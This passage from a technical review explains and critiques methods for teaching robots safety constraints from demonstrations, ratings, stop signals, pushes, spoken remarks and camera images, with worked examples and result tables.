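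If the demonstrator could brake at 4 m/s², the constraint at that speed begins half a metre from the person. A robot that waited until that distance to brake would hit the person. But it can use the constraint safely if it treats the learned set as a new keep-out set and calculates how to stay out of it with its own brakes. In this example, it would start braking at 1 metre, which is the correct distance.

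Under ideal conditions, a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot should not make a less agile one too cautious, although Qadri and colleagues expect it to. From any state that is safe for the less agile robot, it can stay safe forever by passing only through states that are also safe for the more agile one. It therefore never has to enter a state that the learned constraint forbids. The constraint causes extra caution only when the robot using it is more agile than the demonstrator. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of the learned constraints forbid, which would approximate the real keep-out set.

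When the demonstrator and the robot have the same dynamics, learning the tube helps, because a safety filter depends on where the robot can still recover. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does this with Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, learning a control barrier function from demonstrations.

### Reasons for avoiding a route

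The three-route example assumed that the person cared only about the listed rewards. If every route is open but the person values the view from the middle one at 2 points, that route's reward is 1 instead of −1. Its probability is then 0.705, close to the 0.731 it would have if the best route were off limits. Ten demonstrations of the middle route are only 1.4 times more likely under the ban than under this preference. If the view is worth 3 points, they are about 5 times more likely under the preference. In either case, a learner that doesn't know about the view will infer that the best route is off limits. Habit can have the same effect, as when someone still takes a detour years after the building work has finished.

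An example from Liu and colleagues suggests a way to tell a preference from a prohibition. The shortest path is worth 10 and the next shortest 9, and people always take the second. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty of, say, 1.5 points would explain this. Now suppose the second path is worth only 8. With the penalty, the shortest path is worth 8.5 and people should switch to it, but with the ban they should not. Liu and colleagues use the example to show that a robot would behave differently in a new setting depending on which it had learned. Researchers could also use this difference as a test, by watching whether people still avoid a place when doing so means giving up more reward.

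This test can't show whether the prohibition is justified. Someone who wrongly believes that a floor is slippery will take almost any detour to avoid it, just as they would if it were slippery. Recording that person on more tasks only increases the robot's confidence in the false prohibition. To correct the error, someone has to test the floor or walk across it knowing that it is safe.

Demonstrations can also pass on unfounded confidence. Suppose a driver takes the braking robot to within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian at full speed, and nobody is hurt only because the pedestrian happens to step aside. The recording looks like a success, so the methods of Chou and colleagues and of Scobee and Sastry would both mark the state as safe. One such run is enough, however many careful runs avoid that state, because a constraint has to be consistent with every demonstration.

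Most of the experiments avoided these problems because their experts were computer programs. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Qadri and colleagues, the researchers trained each expert with the true constraint, so its demonstrations didn't reflect any mistake about what was off limits. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to some experts' actions and still learned policies that were as safe as the experts and performed better. But random noise averages out over many demonstrations, unlike a false belief that the demonstrators share.

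### Asking people to show what feels dangerous

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork if people show it where danger begins. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe SECURE, a system they built to learn this way. Because people can't reasonably be asked to demonstrate an injury, they demonstrate "near-dangerous" states. These should surround the real danger, so that the robot would have to pass through them first. If someone sets this boundary far from any likely harm, SECURE still keeps the robot from crossing it.

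SECURE trains a neural network to act as a control barrier function, which is positive for the states people showed as safe and negative for the near-dangerous ones. A separate policy, learned from demonstrations of the task, generates a batch of possible actions at each step. SECURE keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition and averages them, so that the robot still moves towards its goal. If the average fails the condition, SECURE uses the closest action that passes. If too few actions pass, it samples more widely.

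Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that imitates demonstrations without a safety filter.

| Task | Successful runs, baseline | Successful runs, SECURE | Dangerous runs, baseline | Dangerous runs, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 randomly moving cars (simulated) | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Pushing a top-heavy block (simulated) | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
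| Cutting food near a human arm (real robot, ten runs) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

SECURE had examples of danger that the baseline lacked, so the results reflect that extra information as much as the barrier function. In another simulation, where Yang and colleagues knew the correct answer, the network still classed 4.1 per cent of unsafe states as safe. They also report that SECURE worked well with up to half of its labels wrong. This is surprising, because randomly flipping half of the labels in equal groups of safe and unsafe states would leave no information about which states were dangerous.

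Twelve people then taught a robot arm to serve coffee by guiding it with their hands. Afterwards the robot replayed the motion and paused at four points. At each pause, participants moved their arms around the robot and tilted the cup to show which positions and angles were safe and which were unsafe. In a second session, they reached for a book while the robot set down the coffee beside them, and they rated the robot after every run.

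Yang and colleagues trained the task policy and the barrier function each on either the participant's own data or everyone's. The table gives the average ratings for all four combinations.

| Task policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
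| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to a shared policy with a personal barrier, and Yang and colleagues suggest that personal safety limits may be worth learning. One participant said that a personal barrier was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another found the shared one overly safe. But when the policy was learned from the participant's own data, the shared barrier scored higher on all three ratings. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show whether personal barriers make people feel safer.

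It also can't show whether the barrier itself made people feel safer, because nobody worked beside a robot without one. Both safety columns record participants' opinions, not actual safety.

Another problem is that people showed the boundary by moving their arms around a stationary robot. A stationary robot needs no distance to stop, so someone may correctly judge a position to be safe even though it would be too close to a moving robot arm. The barrier condition gives some protection by limiting how fast the robot can approach the boundary. But SECURE doesn't separately calculate where physical danger begins, so it doesn't correct a boundary that a trusting person has drawn too close to that point.

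## Learning from stop signals, ratings and corrections

To demonstrate a task, people have to be able to do it, often by steering a machine that moves nothing like a human body. Watching a robot and objecting to what it does is much easier. From about 2021, researchers began to teach robots safety limits using ratings, presses of a stop button, thumbs-down verdicts and small pushes. Each of these takes a person a second or two but provides less information than a demonstration, so the robot needs stronger assumptions about why the person gave it.

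### Ratings that adjust a shield

Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) objected that formal methods for guaranteeing safety usually assume everything around the robot behaves as badly as possible, which tends to restrict the robot too much. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared online in 2021, they proposed aiming instead for robots that people perceive as safe.

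The method has two loops. In the inner loop, the robot learns its task by reinforcement learning while a shield blocks some of its actions. One number, θ (theta), determines how strict the shield is. For a robot that drives among people, θ is the minimum distance it must keep from them. In the outer loop, people watch examples of what the robot has learned and rate them. Their ratings change θ, and the robot trains again.

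Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors, explains the arithmetic. The scale runs from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". A rating of "fine" counts as a vote for the current θ, and any other rating counts as a vote for a value some fixed amount to one side. "Very safe" is therefore a request to loosen the shield. The mean and variance of the votes define a normal distribution that represents what people want. The program draws n samples from it and uses them to update its own normal distribution for θ:

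new variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

new mean = new variance × (n × x̄/σ² + μ₀/σ₀²)

Here μ₀ and σ₀² are the program's old mean and variance, x̄ is the mean of the samples, and σ² is the variance of the human distribution. The new mean is a weighted average of the old estimate and the votes, with more weight on whichever is less spread out. The loops repeat until an update barely changes the distribution.

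Suppose the program starts with a minimum distance of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten people watch the robot, and six rate it "very unsafe", three "fine" and one "very safe". Each "very unsafe" counts as a vote for 1.25 metres, each "fine" for 1 metre and each "very safe" for 0.75 metres. The votes average 1.125 metres with a variance of 0.028. If the program draws ten samples and their mean is also 1.125, the new estimate is 1.12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05.

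The program's confidence depends partly on the number of samples the designer sets. With 100 samples instead of ten, the standard deviation would fall below 0.02 metres, even though the data would still be the same ten ratings from ten people. A narrow distribution is therefore not good evidence that many people agree.

Marta and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people and a simulated lunar lander, where "safe" meant keeping the main engine at or below 85 per cent. θ converged to the right limit, and the lander learned better with the shield than without it. When up to half of the ratings were random, θ still converged but took longer, presumably because random ratings are as likely to loosen the shield as to tighten it. They then ran two user studies with a mobile robot moving around people, and they report that the robot's behaviour converged to something people perceived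 as safe.

The update does not take the robot's brakes into account. The trusting observer from the braking example would rate that robot "very safe" at a distance of 1 metre, and the shield would loosen until the robot came too close to stop.

Pek also describes a later system, by van Waveren and colleagues, that builds a shield from a single answer. When the robot fails, it shows a non-expert what it did and asks how to avoid the failure. The person can suggest a different action or a substitute for a missing item, or forbid an action. In one simulation, a robot delivering coffee kept getting stuck on carpets. Someone told it never to drive onto a carpet, and after retraining with that ban it always succeeded. The ban works for that room, but it would also keep a robot off carpets it could cross. Pek warns that incorrect feedback can produce solutions that don't generalise.

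Both systems have to ask people for their opinions. Marta (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* includes the shield work, points out that such requests are costly and burdensome and can make the interaction worse. A stop button avoids this problem because people press it only when they object to something.

### What a stop signal says about the future

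Someone who presses a stop button is usually worried about what the robot is about to do. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, built this into their model of the person. Each action in each state has a hidden danger c, which is zero or more. The probability that the person stops the robot in state s is

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × D)

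where D is the total danger the person expects from then on, with danger t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the γ in the barrier condition. It determines how far ahead the person looks, while α determines how readily they react. Raising either makes the person stop the robot earlier.

The table shows the formula's results when the robot is heading for a single hazard with a danger of 1 and α is 1.

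| Steps until the hazard | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 11% | 49% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 31% |

These are the probabilities of a stop at one particular step. A person with a γ of 0.98 can press the button at many steps along the way, so they will almost certainly stop the robot long before it reaches the hazard. The same stop therefore suggests a distant hazard if the person is cautious and a close one if they are not.

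The robot records the states in which it was stopped and the policy it was following each time. It also records runs that nobody stopped, and treats them as evidence of safety. It then estimates the danger of each state as a weighted sum of features, which come from a neural network it has already trained on the task. It finds the weights with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes to them and tends to keep those that make the recorded stops and uninterrupted runs more probable. This produces a range of plausible weights. Finally, the robot subtracts the estimated danger from its reward and retrains, which penalizes dangerous states without forbidding them.

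Poletti and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, with a robot that had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. The robot first trained for 500 epochs (rounds of training) without learning to avoid the hazards. A simulated teacher then gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 interactions. Afterwards it earned about five times as much reward as the best of three robots that had trained without a teacher, one of them for 5,500 epochs. The teacher followed exactly the formula that the robot assumed, so the test couldn't show what happens when people behave differently.

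To check the formula against real people, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a robot that had not learned about the hazards. In each video, the robot hit at most one hazard. Volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, when. For four of the videos, the researchers compared the answers with the model's stopping times at four values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98. In three of those videos, the volunteers' median stopping time was close to at least one of the model's times.

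This result is encouraging but not a strict test, because a model with four tries per video has a good chance of coming close to the median. A robot would also have to use one value of γ for the same person in every situation. The volunteers named a moment in a recording, so their answers don't include the delay of a real button press.

The formula does allow for one kind of false belief, because D depends on what the person thinks the robot will do next, which may not be what it will do. Suppose a robot is about to turn away from a wall, but the person watching expects it to drive straight on and stops it. If the robot assumes the person knew its plan, it will look for a danger along the turn, where there is none. Poletti and colleagues have the teacher update a belief about the robot's policy after each round, which should make such mistakes rarer as the person gets to know the robot.

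### Blaming single moments for a bad run

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) collect feedback between rounds of training, so a person doesn't have to react quickly while watching the robot in real time. The evaluator, who may be a person or a program, watches a whole run, then labels each of its equal-length segments safe or unsafe. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to be less consistent if they have to count violations or decide how much danger is too much.

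The difficulty is that an "unsafe" label doesn't show which state was to blame. If every state has some probability of being safe, the probability that the segment is safe is the product of them all:

P(segment safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In principle, the robot could choose the probabilities that best explain the labels, but training becomes unstable because the product of the steps' probabilities shrinks very quickly as a run gets longer. For a run of 1,000 steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004.

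Chirra and colleagues replace this with a much cruder rule, which gives every state the label of its segment. A neural network then learns to predict the labels of single states. With enough data, its estimate for a state approaches

p = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

and the robot treats the state as unsafe if p is below one half. Truly unsafe states always get the right label, because any segment that contains one is unsafe. Safe states sometimes get the wrong label, but the hope is that they also appear in enough safe segments to make up for it.

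When an evaluator labels whole runs, a robot can mistake a safe place for an unsafe one. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs down a corridor, all starting at the same doorway, and in 70 of them it gets too close to somebody at the far end. The evaluator labels those 70 runs unsafe. The doorway's p, the share of runs through it that were labelled safe, is then 0.3, and the robot marks the doorway as unsafe. If the robot makes another 100 runs and 80 of them are safe, p rises to 110/200, or 0.55, and the robot no longer marks the doorway as unsafe. Cutting each run in half would have prevented the mistake, because the doorway would have appeared only in safe segments, but the evaluator would have had twice as many segments to judge.

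Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, these errors can make the learned cost too high but never too low, so a robot that keeps the learned cost within a limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake. If an overconfident evaluator labels a dangerous run safe, every state in that run gets a "safe" label, including the dangerous one.

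They also wanted to ask for as few verdicts as possible. Their program sends a run to the evaluator only if the run contains enough states unlike any that the evaluator has already judged. To check this quickly, it converts each state into a short binary string, using a method that usually gives similar states the same string, and keeps a count of the strings that have occurred. As the robot settles into a routine, fewer of its runs are new, so the program sends fewer to the evaluator. The program made about 1,950 queries on average. With a limit of 2,000 queries, the alternatives they tried, such as choosing runs at random or choosing those with the least certain network predictions, produced worse results.

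The learned cost then goes into PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for maximising reward while keeping the total cost below a limit. It multiplies the cost by a penalty that rises whenever the robot exceeds the limit. The table compares the results with those of the same algorithm given the true cost. The limit was zero in the first three tasks, so the table shows the percentage of steps that broke the rule. The limit was 40 in the last two.

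| Simulated task | Each verdict covers | Reward, learned cost | Reward, known cost | Violations, learned cost | Violations, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot driving in a circle | Whole run | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car driving in a circle | Whole run | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | Whole run | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Simple robot reaching goals among obstacles | One step | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
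| Car reaching goals among obstacles | One step | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |

The comparison puts the learned cost at a disadvantage, because its figures are averages over six runs while the others come from the best run. Still, the learned version earned at least about 80 per cent as much reward in 7 of the 11 tasks. The car driving in a circle did worse, probably because the learned cost marked too many safe states as unsafe. Raising the cost limit a little to compensate improved its performance, but nobody can know in advance how far the limit can be raised before it allows real violations.

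Asking about whole segments is meant to save the evaluator from judging every step, but this wasn't possible for the tasks in the "one step" rows. In the tasks with obstacles, the robot touches them too briefly for longer segments to work. In three simulated driving tasks, an untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues also transferred a learned cost function from a simple robot to a four-legged one. On the circle task, the four-legged robot broke the rule in 0.18 per cent of steps with the transferred cost function and 0.63 per cent with the true cost function, but it also earned less reward (2.00 against 2.69). The transferred function was learned from labels that marked only actual violations. Constraints learned from demonstrations are harder to transfer because they also reflect the demonstrator's difficulty in stopping. For the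 transfer to work, the researchers left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function. Such a function can't represent the preferences of somebody who is content with a robot 1 metre away when it is moving slowly but not when it is moving at 2 m/s.

In these experiments, a script that knew the true cost gave all the feedback. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from people is noisier and that the method needs testing with them. The method also doesn't estimate how often the learned cost will miss something a person would have flagged, a problem that calibrated warning systems address.

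### How a push rules out constraints

A stop or a thumbs-down shows the robot that something is wrong but not what to do about it. The direction of a push gives the robot a hint. Earlier methods for learning from pushes also used their strength, so a person who pushed too hard could make the robot overreact. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction, so a person can indicate "left" without deciding how far.

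The robot in their method uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, takes the first step of the plan, and then plans again. Its safety constraint is a function g that is negative for safe plans and reaches zero at the limit:

g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ

The φs are features of the plan that the designer chooses, such as the robot's position relative to various points. The weights, θ₁ to θᵣ, are unknown, and each possible set of weights is a different idea of what is safe. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

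task cost − w × ln(−g)

where w is a small positive number. The second term becomes enormous as g approaches zero, which keeps the robot away from the limit.

Xie and colleagues assume that, with the person's own weights in g, a push would on average improve the plan according to this formula. They also assume that people push before the robot has left the region they consider safe, since correcting a car after a crash is useless. After each push, the robot therefore discards every set of weights under which the push would have made the plan worse or the plan was already unsafe. Each possible set of weights can be pictured as a point in a box. Because g is a weighted sum, each push removes part of the box with flat cuts, and the person's real weights should be in the part that remains.

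In the simplest case, the robot has to learn only one number, such as the distance it should keep from someone. Suppose that distance is between 0 and 4 metres. The robot tries 2 metres. If the person pushes it away, the distance must be more than 2 metres, so the robot tries 3. If the person then waves it closer, the distance is between 2 and 3 metres, so it tries 2.5. Each correction halves the range, so seven corrections narrow it to about 3 centimetres.

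With more unknowns, the robot has to choose its next guess more carefully. One of the cuts always passes through the current guess, so if that guess is near the edge of the remaining region, the push might remove very little. Xie and colleagues fit the largest ellipsoid inside the region and guess its centre. This guarantees that each push removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. The guaranteed minimum is half with two weights but only a twentieth with 20.

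The guarantee puts an upper limit on the number of corrections. In one test, a simulated pendulum had to learn two weights to within 0.02, starting from a square region of possible weights with sides of length 8. The region must shrink from an area of 64 to π × 0.02², or about 0.00126, which takes 15.6 halvings. (Xie and colleagues give 17.28, the result of the same calculation without π.) Over 50 runs, guessing the centre of the region took 11.8 simulated corrections on average. Guessing a random point took 11.9, though the number varied more from run to run. A method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240.

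The method can also detect when the person's idea of safety was outside the box from the start. In the one-number example, a person who wants 5 metres will keep pushing the robot away, and its guesses will approach 4, the edge of the original range. When the final guess is very close to an edge, the program reports that it has probably failed. It has no such check for a mistaken push. Suppose the person wants 1.5 metres but accidentally pushes the robot away when it tries 2. The robot permanently discards everything below 2 metres. However often the person then waves it closer, its guesses approach 2, and because 2 is far from either edge of the original range, the program reports success.

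The assumption that people push in time is riskier. When McPherson and colleagues collected interventions, about 10 per cent came after the simulated car could no longer avoid the obstacle. If somebody pushes that late, Xie's method discards every constraint that would have forbidden the robot's plan, so it treats a plan that was about to end in a crash as safe. The person can also press an emergency stop, but the robot only restarts from a safe position and learns nothing from the stop, although Poletti and colleagues found this signal very useful.

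Fifteen people at Arizona State University tried the method in two simulated games and on a real robot arm. In the first game, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a narrow gate whose position it had not been given. A trial succeeded once the drone had reached six targets in a row without a collision, and failed after 25 corrections or if the person gave up. In the second game, they taught a robot arm to reach through a slot. They taught the real arm by hand to pour water into a sink as the arm moved past, and the watering pot stayed sealed until they were satisfied. The pour succeeded if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink.

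| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A few minutes of pushing was usually enough. Xie and colleagues blame most of the failures on wrong pushes, such as telling the drone to go up when it needed to go down. For future work, they suggest cutting less strictly and filtering out pushes that look like mistakes.

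People also taught the drone only part of the constraint. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept drifting towards the top edge and people kept pushing it down. The average learned constraint matched the top edge well but did not include the bottom one. The drone would have failed with a target below the gate. The same thing happens when robots learn from demonstrations.

People in these games could see the gate and the slot and wanted to avoid hitting them, so their idea of safety was almost the same as actual safety. The experiments show that people can quickly teach a robot their idea of safety, but the experiments don't test what happens when that idea is wrong.

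Several methods learned safety constraints from human feedback before Xie and colleagues' method, which they believe is the first to do so. McPherson and colleagues learned supervisors' safe sets from interventions in 2018, and the feedback shield and the stop-signal method also came earlier. Xie and colleagues describe their advance better elsewhere in the paper, where they make the narrower claim that theirs is the first method to learn constraints while the robot is running and to guarantee either success or a warning of failure.

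### Should the robot ask, or wait?

People give Chirra's program a verdict when it prompts them, but they can press a stop button or push a robot whenever they choose. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. It stopped automatically whenever it came within 1 metre of anyone.

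Participants gave feedback by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Twenty-three people could open this question whenever they liked. For another 21, it appeared after every third crate. The researchers excluded four more people who completed the session without giving any feedback. After a session of up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe they had felt, how demanding the work was and how much control they had.

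| | Person chose when to respond | System asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Positive responses | 78% | 93% |

People who chose when to give feedback gave fewer responses but objected more. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.2 thumbs-down per person, compared with 0.6 for people whom the system asked. A robot could therefore learn more from the smaller set of responses about where it makes people uneasy.

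People's responses also matched their feelings better when they chose the moment to respond than when the system asked. Coroiu and colleagues modelled how the chance of a thumbs-up depended on the person's perceived safety score from the questionnaire. An extra unit of perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by only 1.07 when the system asked, but by about 2.9 when people chose, which would raise the share of positive responses from 78 to 91 per cent. The difference between the two slopes on a log-odds scale was 1.0, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The interval is wide, so the real advantage could be small or very large.

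The researchers also checked whether the feedback reflected physical danger. They measured threat as the inverse of the time to collision, so a robot 2 metres away and approaching at 1 m/s, which would arrive in 2 seconds, had a threat of 0.5. For each response, they took the highest threat in the preceding five seconds. The groups differed by only 0.16, and the interval, from −0.01 to 0.35, included zero.

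The estimates don't really support Coroiu and colleagues' interpretation of this result, that people who choose when to give feedback are more sensitive to safety violations. People whom the system asked for feedback gave slightly fewer thumbs-up as the threat increased (a slope of −0.11, also not clearly different from zero). If the model counts a thumbs-up as 1, adding 0.16 gives a slope of about 0.05 for the people who chose when to respond, so their approval hardly changed with the threat. The feedback that best tracked perceived safety was therefore no better a guide to how close the robot was to hitting somebody. This may not be surprising, since the robot in the simulation always stopped in time.

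The researchers give two reasons why people may have answered the system's question so positively. It appeared just after the robot delivered a crate, when people may have been pleased with it. The word "sufficient" may also have discouraged complaints, because the automatic stop prevented every collision, so the distance was always technically sufficient even when it felt too small. A question about comfort, asked as the robot passed, might have produced a different result. The experiment compares only one set of prompts with free choice, so it can't show that asking people is always worse.

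The participants were also colleagues from the researchers' own institute, which specialises in AI safety, and nobody trained a robot on their feedback. Free choice did not clearly reduce the workload either, even though it meant answering fewer questions. A robot that waits for people to respond also needs a way to interpret the silence of those who never do. Researchers can reasonably exclude these people from an experiment, but a robot in a workshop must still account for anyone standing next to it.

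Coroiu and colleagues began by reviewing earlier studies in which robots learned from human feedback. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 that used real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the people. Satisfaction was the most common measure of how the robot affected people, followed by mental workload. Half of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Only one of the 20 measured perceived safety. The review discusses Marta and colleagues' shield but doesn't count it as measuring perceived safety, presumably because its safety ratings were used to train the robot and not to evaluate it afterwards.

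## Learning constraints from spoken comments and images

When someone presses a stop button, the robot has to infer what they objected to. With a spoken comment such as "stay away from the spill", the person can name the hazard, often before the robot gets near it. The robot still has to find the spill in its camera image, work out which part of the floor it covers and recalculate where it can safely drive.

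A robot that learns constraints from spoken comments can go wrong in four ways. The speaker may be wrong about the danger, for example by mistaking a shiny patch of floor for a spill. The speaker's words may be vague. The robot may attach the words to the wrong object, or it may mispredict what its own actions will do. These errors are hard to tell apart by watching the robot, because any of them can make it avoid a harmless place or enter a harmful one. They need different fixes, though, since a better camera or language model can't correct a speaker's mistake about the floor.

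### Adding a patch of floor to the keep-out set

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that turns a remark into a constraint while the robot is driving. The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture, which form its keep-out set, and a value function computed from that map. When somebody speaks, the update has three steps:

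1. A vision-language model, which is a neural network that matches pictures with text, receives the current camera image and everything the person has said so far. It draws a box around whatever fits the description.
2. A depth camera gives the distance to the points in the box, so the program can project the box onto the floor plan. That patch of floor joins the keep-out set.
3. The program recomputes the value function. Normally this computation starts from the signed distance to the keep-out set and updates the states repeatedly until their values settle. Santos and colleagues start from the previous value function instead. A new patch mostly affects states near it, so most of the values are already right and the computation finishes sooner.

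From then on, the safety filter treats the spill as it would treat a wall.

Santos and colleagues tested how much wording matters by describing the same area in several ways. In a simulated living room with a workout corner, "floormat and weights" produced a patch 0.83 times the true area, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true area, covering most of the room. In a hallway, four descriptions of a rug all produced patches of about the right size. The patches overlapped the true areas rather poorly in both scenes, mainly because the program ignored parts far from the robot.

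They then had the robot drive through both scenes. Only the version with both the language model and the safety filter stayed out of the forbidden area and avoided collisions. Another version had no filter and passed the same patches to a planner that only penalised entering the forbidden areas. It collided in the living room and drove over the rug in the hallway.

The results were similar on a real wheeled robot, which the researchers told to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". With the filter, it reached its goal in 26.2 seconds, compared with 17.6 seconds for a robot that drove through the tape. All of these tests used a fixed start and goal, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

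One failure in the living room happened because the command came too late. It came 12 seconds into the trip and the update took 3 seconds, so the robot could not avoid the mat completely, and the filter could only steer it out again as fast as possible. The braking robot from earlier, moving at 2 m/s, would cover 6 metres during such an update and need another metre to stop, so someone would have to mention the spill while the robot was still at least 7 metres away. A robot that can stop would do better to brake as soon as it hears a warning and compute the update afterwards.

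### Leaving the details to a language model

Many remarks are about how a robot should move, rather than which areas it should avoid. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a large language model, GPT-4o, to fill in a form for each instruction, with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a speed limit. "Be extra careful near stairs" can become a combined limit, which the robot breaks only if it is both too close and too fast.

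Feng and colleagues also replaced the boxes with more exact outlines of objects. They compared the two in simulated homes and gardens with perfect sensors, using their own safety filter for both. When told to avoid an area, the robot obeyed in every trial with outlines and in 70 per cent of trials with boxes. The boxes also blocked so much of the floor that 45 per cent of the trials ran out of time, compared with 5 per cent for the outlines. In a real office, the researchers told a robot not to go under a standing desk. With outlines it found a way round, but with boxes it ran out of time.

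The language model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. A form counted as correct if it was a sensible reading of the instruction, which may not be what the speaker meant. Someone who says "slowly," for example, hasn't given a speed, so the model has to choose one, and a person who meant walking pace would get the same limit as a person who meant a crawl.

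One of the instructions, "Fruits can fall from the trees", was a claim rather than an order. The system turned it into a constraint without checking whether there was any fruit. With this remark and the one about stairs, the robot never broke the constraint, but it reached its goal in only 60 per cent of trials.

### Spilling from an open bag

Some dangers can't be marked as an area of floor to avoid. If a robot arm yanks up the closed end of an open bag of sweets, the sweets will fall out. The keep-out set contains the states in which sweets are on the table, but the robot has to act before then to prevent the spill, and the equations for sweets sliding inside a soft bag are hard to write down.

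Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the equations with a world model. This is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, called a latent state, and predicts how z will change after each possible action. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failures. The value function then satisfies

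V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) that any action can achieve}

where z′ is the predicted next state. V means the same as before, with ℓ in place of the signed distance. A latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, far too many for an exact calculation, so the robot estimates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It can practise spilling there without making a mess.

A supervisor deciding when to intervene has to predict the robot's motion, but someone labelling an image only has to see whether there are sweets on the table. A false belief about the robot therefore can't affect the label. The world model predicts the motion instead of the person, and its predictions can also be wrong.

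Nakamura and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car. With good training data, their image-based policy kept the car safe when started from 240 of 250 states where safety was possible, compared with 246 for a policy that had the car's exact position. They then trained a world model only on recordings in which the car went straight or turned left. This model classified states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle, much as a cautious observer who underestimates a robot's brakes might judge a situation unsafe when the robot could still stop in time.

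In another simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks were lying down, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With a rival filter based on estimated risk, a block fell in 22 per cent of trials and the arm failed to finish the task in 70 per cent.

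For the real bag, the researchers collected 1,300 recordings, including 150 spills, and labelled the failures by hand. They tested the filter on a controller that had learned a bad way to lift the bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer than the Skittles bag it was trained on. The images were probably similar enough for the network to recognise a bag, but the world model had no data on how the stiffer bags would move.

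### Correcting a motion instead of stopping it

That filter switches abruptly from the task to the safest available action, which often prevents a spill by stopping the robot from lifting the object at all. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, therefore wanted a control barrier function, which would change each action only as much as necessary. Their condition requires the safety value after an action to be at least α times the value after the safest action. With an α of 0.85, the action at each step can give up at most 15 per cent of the value that the safest action would give.

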